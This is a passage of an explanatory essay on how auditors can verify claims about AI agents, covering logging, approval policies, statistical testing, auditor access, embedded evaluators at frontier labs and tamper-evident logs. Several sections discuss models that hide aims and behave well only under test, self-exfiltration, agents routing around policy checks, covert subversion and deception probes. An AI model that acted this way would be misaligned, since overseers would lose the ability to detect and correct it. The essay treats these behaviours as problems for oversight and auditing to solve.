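1. **What counts as approval?** The firm could count a click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the agent's own software writes that record. Its policy, called P-7, instead requires a permission from an authorization server, a separate program that issues and records permissions. The permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. Permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.
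2. **Which emails?** The firm chooses emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
3. **Which records?** There are three, each with a different writer: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of permissions, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The gateway's log is the independent record of what the agent sent.
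4. **What is the rule?** The auditor takes each of these emails from the gateway's log and looks for a permission with the same recipient and hash that a person had approved beforehand and that was valid when the agent sent the email.

The claim is now "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3."

This claim is much narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent can give away a secret in the body of a message. Even for emails with attachments, P-7 doesn't tie the approval to the message text, so a person could approve the right file and the agent could write anything in the email. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim doesn't apply to April or to later versions of the policy, and none of the three records can show what the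 approver understood.

Some of this narrowing is sensible. Zhao defends batch approval by arguing that people asked to approve every action separately may start to click without thinking. Leaving out emails without attachments is harder to defend if customers worry about leaks. The firm could extend the policy to message text, or at least publish the narrow claim instead of the broad one.

### Other claims that companies make about agents

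Zhao treats five other common claims in the same way.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records whose identifiers for the model, tools and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged" | Each action, with details such as its recipient, matched in both directions against an independent record that all such actions must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
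| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, checked against records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures checked against keys and a reference copy that another party holds; a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Whether anyone could tamper with the log; events that no second record covers |
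| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The exact version tested; results for each data source beside those of a trivial method; a repeat run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The claim about logs needs separate evidence that no entry was changed and that no event was left out. Signatures can show that an entry was changed, but not that an event was never recorded.

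Zhao illustrates the evaluation claim with a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, which tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than they need. One method scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources it did slightly worse than a rule that flagged every configuration. A company that published only the 0.654 would be telling the truth, but the score would not help a buyer whose agents resemble those two sources.

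### One missing field can defeat a large log

Many claims are likely to fail on the third item in Zhao's definition, the records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that a single missing field (one item in a record, such as a time or a name) can make it impossible to decide whether a policy was followed, however much else the company logs. An auditor can decide only if every field needed to judge the policy can be recovered from the relevant records taken together.

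Suppose a company requires someone other than the requester to approve each payment its invoice agent makes. The agent's log for payment 118 records the amount, the supplier, the time, the approver (Bob) and thirty technical details, but not who requested the payment. The auditor can't tell whether the payment complied, because the log entry would be the same whether Alice requested it, which the policy allows, or Bob did, which it forbids. If the log had 40,000 such entries, the auditor couldn't judge any of those payments.

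The missing field prevents a verdict only if it is absent from every relevant record. If the purchasing system stored the requester's name under the same invoice number, the auditor could combine the two records and reach a verdict. The fields needed can also vary by case. A payment that nobody approved breaks the policy whoever requested it, so an auditor with a complete record of approvals could still find some violations.

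Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, but it means a company should word a claim and list its fields before the period it covers begins. The company can start logging the requester's name tomorrow, but if no record contains the name for March, no later analysis can supply it.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) identifies two kinds of information that ordinary logs tend to lack. The first is the legal category of an event, such as whether an email contained protected data, and the second is the relation between events. For example, one agent might read a confidential file about a takeover and another might message the trading desk. The company permits both actions, so there is a breach only if information from the file reached the message, which a log that only lists the two actions can't show.

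Janssen applies the same reasoning to human oversight. A log may show that an agent acted at 10:05 with permission, but not whether anyone had both the authority and the time to stop it. An auditor would need a record of who held that authority and how long they had to use it. Janssen plans to test the theory by giving three panels of experts increasingly detailed records of the same cases, but has not reported results.

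### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Nian and colleagues list five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can say what the agent did, whether it complied and who was responsible. They propose two measures for each.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions on record; share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action |
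| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases on record, such as retries, approvals and handovers; total size of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Share of policies that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the point at which the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
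| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-step scale of protection; time needed to verify the record |

The integrity scale starts at no protection. At the next level, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the top level, entries also carry digital signatures that an outsider can check.

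The two measures for a condition can differ widely. If an agent took 200 relevant actions and its log contains 180, coverage is 90%. But if each entry should have five details and has only one, the auditor has only 20% of the details needed to reconstruct those 180 actions. Coverage also doesn't reflect the length of a missing phase, so a log that lacks one phase in ten scores 90% whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand.

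Lifecycle coverage is perhaps the least obvious of the five. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only the final email would show no sign of the blocked attempt, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

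These measures are easier to define than to calculate. If a log records 180 of an agent's 200 actions, its coverage is 90%, but the auditor can't calculate this from the log alone and needs an independent record of the total. Each company also has to set its own passing scores, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what score is good enough.

Keeping better records needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of a program written by members of their group. The program checks each action before the agent takes it and writes a signed record, which typically added 8.3 milliseconds per action. It recorded which component acted, but only part of the chain of people and programs behind the action.

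### Duties that records can't settle

An auditor can't tell from a system's logs whether its overseer understands its limitations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking. In the first, the auditor works through a checklist and asks whether the overseer has received adequate training. This is cheap, but people can complete a course without learning anything. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the auditor counts how many faulty outputs they notice and correctly override. This gives much better evidence, but it costs more, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test as staff and software change.

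A company can turn such a test into a claim an auditor can check: "In March, every overseer on duty caught at least 18 of 20 errors planted in the agent's work." That would reassure a customer more than a training certificate. It still wouldn't prove understanding, because an overseer might catch those errors and miss a new kind.

Other parts of Article 14 are easier to turn into checkable claims. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time, which an auditor can test by trying to do so. *SARC* (2026) turns the power to override into a rule that software can apply. A person has 600 seconds to review an action, and the software refuses the action if nobody answers. An auditor can check this from timestamps. The rule keeps the person's power to refuse and adds a safe default, but complying with it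 doesn't show that ten minutes is long enough to understand the action.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that for human oversight to work, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be available. An auditor can often check from access records whether an overseer had permission to stop the system. To find out whether overseers notice warnings, the auditor has to watch them work or test them. A report on human oversight should say which of these conditions the auditor checked and draw no conclusions about the others.

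### True claims that miss the point

The firm could satisfy P-7 with a manager who approves 600 emails an hour, or one every six seconds. This would support the March claim, but almost nobody would call it effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly interprets Article 14 as requiring more than a person's presence in the chain of decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

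The broad statement was no better, since nobody could check it, but a customer may rely more heavily on a useless claim once an auditor has confirmed it. The accountants' rules address this problem by requiring criteria to be relevant and complete, so an auditor who knows that readers care about effective oversight shouldn't accept P-7 as the only test of it.

The firm could add claims about the quality of the reviews. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers reject or correct outputs, how much time they spend and what training they have. It also advises reading individual cases, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Reviewers might be correcting trivial errors, or the system might perform badly.

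### Who gets to word the claim

Whoever words a claim can largely decide the verdict. A company that knows its agent sends careless messages can limit the claim to attachments, to a quiet month, or to records that the company controls. Langer and colleagues add that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company could justify its arrangement afterwards as the best available.

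Auditors can also set the criteria they audit against. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, wrote criteria for audits under New York's hiring law, which they carry out commercially. Besides the calculation the law requires, they asked the audited company to assess the risk of bias and to make someone accountable for it who can influence changes to the product. They argue that the calculation isn't reliable without these safeguards, which seems right. But they acknowledge that little prevents a rival auditor from leaving the safeguards out, and a client looking for an easy pass might prefer that auditor.

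Setting the claim before anyone reads the records prevents the crudest form of manipulation. The IAASB also forbids auditors to agree to change the terms of the work without reasonable justification. If the terms change, the auditor must not disregard evidence obtained earlier. So if the auditor has already found an unapproved email without an attachment, the firm can't exclude that finding by narrowing the claim to emails with attachments.

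These rules don't help if the company chose a convenient claim from the start. Lam and colleagues want standard, public criteria, which would give the company less freedom to choose its own claim, although large companies may influence whoever writes the standards. Until such criteria exist, the people who rely on the claim should have a say in its wording. A bank could tell the company with the invoice agent which payments it cares about and which records it will accept. Members of the public have no such bargaining power, so a regulator would have to negotiate the wording for them.

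Neither Zhao nor Nian and colleagues have tried their method in a real audit. Zhao made up the records in the email case and ran no agent. Nian and colleagues tested separate tools from their own group but did not run a complete audit on any deployed system. The two papers also share several authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In the test Zhao describes, researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole records, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how often an ordinary company's claims would be undecidable, or how much work it would take to find out.

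## What an auditor can learn by testing the system

An auditor can give the agent a few thousand invoices today and watch what it does, even if nobody logged a field in March and it can't be recovered. Testing needs no history of use, so it works on a system that has poor records or hasn't launched yet. But it can't show how an older version of the agent behaved in March.

### Four degrees of access

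A customer can send a system inputs and read its outputs. Auditors often negotiate for more access, and what they can find depends heavily on the access they get.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Inputs and outputs | Whether the system does something when asked, and how often it fails |
| Documents | Also the company's own test results, risk assessments and descriptions of training | What the company already knows, which versions exist, and where to aim the tests |
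| Partial internals | Also some of the numbers the model computes as it works (activations), or copies saved during training (checkpoints) | Whether the model's internal state conflicts with its output, and when in training a behaviour appeared |
| Full internals | All the model's weights, with freedom to run, alter and retrain it | Which parts of the model cause a behaviour, and whether more training brings out a hidden ability |

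Researchers call these black-box (or behavioural), outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access.

Queries can reveal more when the developer gives the auditor more than the public product. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly through queries, but OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, which lacks safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. The railfree version is useful because the public product may give no harmful answers only because a filter catches them, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without that filter. The raw reasoning can show that a model reached a correct answer by cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about the tests. METR also warned that its measurement of the software tasks the model could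 complete depended heavily on its method of analysis.

Documents help an auditor judge an argument that tests alone can't settle. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and had access to the unredacted report and other materials. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, and could tell readers what kind of material Anthropic had cut from the public version.

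### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor gives the invoice agent 3,000 test invoices that all need a person's approval, and the agent asks for approval every time. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.

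The true failure rate could be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.1%. For a system that people use 10 million times a day, 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures daily.

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

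Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for misfiled invoices but would be unacceptable for instructions to make a nerve agent.

A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, so nobody should quietly discard a failed trial as a glitch. The company also shouldn't choose which run the auditor sees. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the company repeats the whole test 20 times, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one run with no failures. An auditor who can't run the test should ask for the results of every run.

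### When the trials don't represent real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 100 invoices and makes 30 slightly reworded copies of each, the agent may treat all 30 copies alike. The 3,000 trials could then provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which support a limit of only 3%. Missed failures also raise the limit. Testers often have another AI model mark the results, and if it misses half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support a limit of only 0.2%.

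OpenAI points out that a model's performance also depends on its environment and the surrounding software, because today's models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. In many tests, a second AI model plays the user and makes up the result of each tool call. An agent that behaves well with a simulated bank may behave differently with a real one that times out halfway through a payment.

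Some failures appear only over long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and then used the failures to design new tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An auditor who had run 3,000 short tests of that model could have reported accurate results for those tests and still missed the problem.

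A failure rate is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers don't pick their requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past a safeguard, an attacker has to find it only once and can then reuse it or post it online. To test claims about misuse, auditors should hire people to attack the system, then report how skilled those people were, how long they had and what they tried.

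### Showing that something is absent

A single success, such as writing a working attack program, proves that a model has a capability, even if later attempts fail. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since a better prompt, better tools or more time might have led to a success. Auditors can reduce this doubt by trying hard to get a success, and if they have full access, they can also train the model on the task to see whether the ability emerges.

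A hidden aim is harder to rule out. A model might copy itself to an outside server if it thought nobody was watching, but behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. Its test results would look the same as those of a model with no such aim, so an auditor could not tell from them whether the model had hidden aims.

What a clean test record shows depends on how well the model can hide its aims. A model that revealed a hidden aim in one of every 1,000 tests on average would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once in 3,000 tests. A long clean record is therefore evidence against a poorly hidden aim, but not against one hidden by a model that always recognises a test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models told tests apart from real use.

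Access to a model's internals can help an auditor. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect a particular state, such as lying. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that rate, false alarms would be a problem at scale. If one in 10,000 of a system's 10 million daily responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all 1,000 of them but also flag about 100,000 honest responses. Researchers also need examples of deception to build a probe, so it could miss a kind they hadn't thought of.

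In another experiment, teams competed to find an aim that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with both the data and tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools rather than the data.

### The gap between the access laws presume and the access auditors get

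Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments rely on behavioural tests for claims those tests can't support. They examined 21 instruments, a term that covers laws, treaties and voluntary guidelines. Seventeen came from 13 jurisdictions between 2019 and early 2026. The other four, included for comparison, were the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a United Nations resolution, a vetoed California bill and the voluntary frameworks of frontier developers.

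For each instrument, they asked what level of access is needed to produce the evidence it accepts, and what level independent evaluators can routinely get. They call the difference the "audit gap". It differs from accountants' expectation gap, which concerns what the public expects of auditors.

They rated an instrument green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if secure arrangements for outside researchers could provide the missing access, and red if evaluators don't have the necessary access at any scale. Of the seven instruments they discuss in detail, California's SB 53 was red because of its claims about catastrophic capabilities. Singapore's AI Verify was green for claims about properties such as fairness and amber for claims about hidden aims. The other five, including the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, were amber.

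Their first two recommendations are inexpensive. Laws should state what behavioural tests can establish, and should treat bounded claims ("the error rate is below 2%") separately from claims that a hidden property is absent. The third is to add evidence about internals to the voluntary testing that evaluators already do. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would supply three kinds of evidence besides refusal rates:

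- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt is of the kind it should refuse;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce the refusals;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training created the mechanism.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. An outside verifier would then reproduce the results in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed. Each check would have a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on a single high-end chip. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and some of the experiments are feasible today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but not yet on the largest frontier models, which worry governments most.

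The ratings rest on the judgement of two people. They had to infer what access each law presumes, since few laws specify it, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They report that the overall result stayed the same when they tested other plausible ratings. The red rating for SB 53 also needs careful interpretation, because that law requires disclosure but no audit.

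The proposed remedy is also limited to claims that a verifier can decide with a set of test prompts, such as whether a model refuses certain requests. This excludes claims such as "This model has no hidden aims." The pilot could therefore produce better evidence about refusals without improving the evidence for the claims that are hardest to verify. Seth and Sankarapu accept that evidence about a model's internals could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence, and say that governments should then narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

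The ratings are also limited to the access that evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Access has since changed at two of the largest developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. Evaluators often received the finished model shortly before its release. Some had broader access by early 2026, when each developer participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provided its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed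 the exercise to be repeated periodically, so that its timing wouldn't depend on product launches.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Apollo says the problem arose during development, long before any final test. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo was seeking such a role itself, but its argument is sound for risks that arise before release, because an auditor who first sees a model in launch week can't observe what it did earlier on the company's own network.

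Anthropic has let METR's staff work inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, data and staff |
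| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, and no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

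Apollo's work looks the most like an audit, because it has four stated claims to check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of them: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Queries could test only the second claim well. Checking the first would require training data, and checking the third would require a complete record of internal use. Goodfire's work, by contrast, looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

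Transluce has published the terms of its OpenAI assessment in unusual detail. It receives no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions. The complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

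The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these restrictions. Companies' strongest models are often internal, and the main argument for embedding evaluators was that risks arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on an internal one, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

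NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could well deter someone with a complaint about a manager. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

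OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is nothing comparable to fix when the finding is that staff ignored a safety rule last summer.

Under these agreements, Apollo, METR and Goodfire now have some access to checkpoints, training records or internals, which weakens Seth and Sankarapu's description of evaluators as seeing little beyond outputs. But every agreement is voluntary and specific to one company, and Seth and Sankarapu chose not to count access of that kind. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can lose the access it needs for its next report. A law such as Illinois's, which includes a right to all reasonably necessary materials, would make an auditor's access more secure.

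### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative result of the new access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). It estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing part of the research.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free of charge. The data covered computing use, staff numbers and test scores. It also included forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR could not have obtained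 these figures by querying the public product.

METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

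Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

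The assessment still has value despite the redactions, just as financial audits do for investors who never see the auditor's working papers. But a financial auditor applies public criteria to fairly settled kinds of evidence, whereas METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might well reach a different conclusion. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted file could reduce this doubt without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

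A companion review was closer to an audit, because Anthropic had made a claim that METR could dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared a section of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have had little basis for that objection.

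### Is the tested system the one in use?

All of this evidence concerns the versions that the evaluators saw. A company may innocently give an auditor last month's model, or connect it to different tools from those its customers use. A dishonest one could supply a specially cautious version. At the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, auditors are supposed to check that the model they audit is the deployed one. For the invoice agent, an auditor could do this in three steps:

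1. Record exactly what the test covered: the model's version and the hash of its weights, the written instructions, the tools and permissions, the filters, and settings such as the payment limit.
2. Get the same list for the live system, preferably straight from the software that runs it, and compare the two item by item.
3. Send the same inputs to the test version and the live one, using an ordinary customer's account that the company can't recognise as the auditor's.

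If the company rents its model from a developer, it won't have the weights and can't calculate their hash. The auditor would need the developer's exact version name and its promise not to change the model under that name.

The third step can catch a substitution that does not appear in the paperwork, but it can take thousands of inputs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to compare rates rather than single replies. Suppose the test version fails to ask for approval 1% of the time and the live version 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, the auditor must send each version about 2,300 inputs. Smaller differences require many more, and a customer's account may have limits on use.

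A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but the auditor has to trust that the live service loads that file for every user. Some services send simple questions to a cheaper model, or switch models when demand is high. The auditor should ask whether the service does either, and test at several times of day. Stronger proof would require hardware attestation of what is running.

### When a finding expires

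Different parts of a system change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues suggest three kinds of follow-up. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture in depth at set intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest changes, including configuration drift, which is the build-up of small changes to a system's settings.

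An expiry condition should be specific enough for a reader to apply. For the invoice agent, the auditor might write: "This finding lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the payment limit." The company should have to tell the auditor about such changes, because readers can't see them. The auditor should also name the exact version of any document under review. For example, METR stated that its review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered the 11 February version, and explained how that review differed from another version dated 3 March.

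The auditor also has to start counting trials again whenever the system changes. Adding 3,000 clean trials of the old version to 3,000 of the new one doesn't justify a limit of 0.05%, since the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. If a company updates its agent every week and the auditor can run only 3,000 trials a week, the limit for any one version can't fall below 0.1%.

Repeating every test after a minor change, such as a reworded greeting, would be wasteful. The auditor could instead run 300 trials after each small change, which puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate if none fails, and repeat the full test after any change to the model, its tools or its permissions. After a small change, the report should give the weaker 1% bound for the updated version until someone repeats the full test.

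## Checking that records are complete and true

The auditor needs records to find out what the invoice agent did last March, because tests of today's agent can't show it. The auditor has to check those records before relying on them. The log lacks integrity if someone changed an entry after the software wrote it, and it lacks completeness if the software skipped an event. The software may also have written something false at the time.

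### What the EU requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Both articles will start to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports the founder's argument that the Omnibus changed when the duties apply but not what companies must log.

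Six months is a short time to keep logs for an annual audit. An auditor who starts work in January on a claim about the previous March could find that the company has lawfully deleted every relevant log, although it must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Anyone commissioning an audit should get the company to agree in advance to keep all logs from the audited period until the auditor has finished.

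Two forthcoming standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, should fill in some of the detail. Neither was final in June, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. In late September, Zhao reported that the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was under approval. According to their listings, European publication is planned for 14 June and 30 May 2027 respectively, about six months before the first logging duties apply. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* describes the European draft as intended for harmonisation under the Act, which would give providers that follow it a presumption of conformity.

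The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 circulated for comment in November 2025, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), has organisations choose which events to log according to risk. These events can include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, signs of an attack, drift in the model's performance and interventions by human overseers. The technical documentation must justify the choice of events, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits due to storage or privacy. It must also cover failures, such as what the system does when the log's storage is full. An auditor should check this early, because an agent that keeps working when its log is full leaves a gap in the record. The auditor can test for this by filling the log's storage on a test copy of the system.

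The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, links logging to four purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, helping customers monitor its operation, and meeting extra rules for systems that identify people remotely. The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate for the system's purpose. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But the provider also assesses the hazards, so an auditor should check that assessment before accepting a short retention period.

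CEN defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Security engineers often use the word to mean only that nobody has changed the log entries. If a company reports "log integrity verified", the auditor should ask which meaning the company intends.

Driouich and colleagues, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, list common logging faults. A company may skip required kinds of event, leave out fields such as the time or the operator, delete logs too soon, log by hand, log only a sample of events, or fail to link entries to the system's version. An auditor can check for most of these faults in an afternoon by reading a few hundred entries. A log with none of them may still contain false entries or lack events, which is much harder to detect.

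### Sealing a log, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent made three payments and logged each one. Many logs give each entry a code, which is a hash of the entry and the previous entry's code. This example replaces the real hash with a simple rule that adds the previous code to the amount, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
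| 1 | £120 to Ash | 37 × (0 + 120) = 4,440 | 440 |
| 2 | £450 to Birch | 37 × (440 + 450) = 32,930 | 930 |
| 3 | £80 to Cedar | 37 × (930 + 80) = 37,370 | 370 |

A real hash function, such as SHA-256, uses the whole entry and produces a far longer code. A forger could easily find two different entries with the same three-digit code, but nobody knows a practical way to find two with the same SHA-256 code.

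A company can protect this log in four ways, each of which leaves a weakness that the next one addresses.

1. **Append-only storage** accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. An employee using the ordinary software can't alter Birch's £450. An administrator who can replace the whole file still can.
2. **A hash chain**, like the one in the table, exposes a careless change. If someone turns £450 into £950, the code for entry 2 should be 430, because 37 × (440 + 950) = 51,430, but the log has 930. Correcting the code to 430 makes entry 3 wrong, since its code should now be 870. The forger can recalculate every later code, though, and the new chain of 440, 430 and 870 is perfectly consistent.
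3. **A digital signature** stops outsiders from passing off a recalculated chain as the original. The software signs the codes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company usually holds the secret key, so it can sign a rewritten chain itself.
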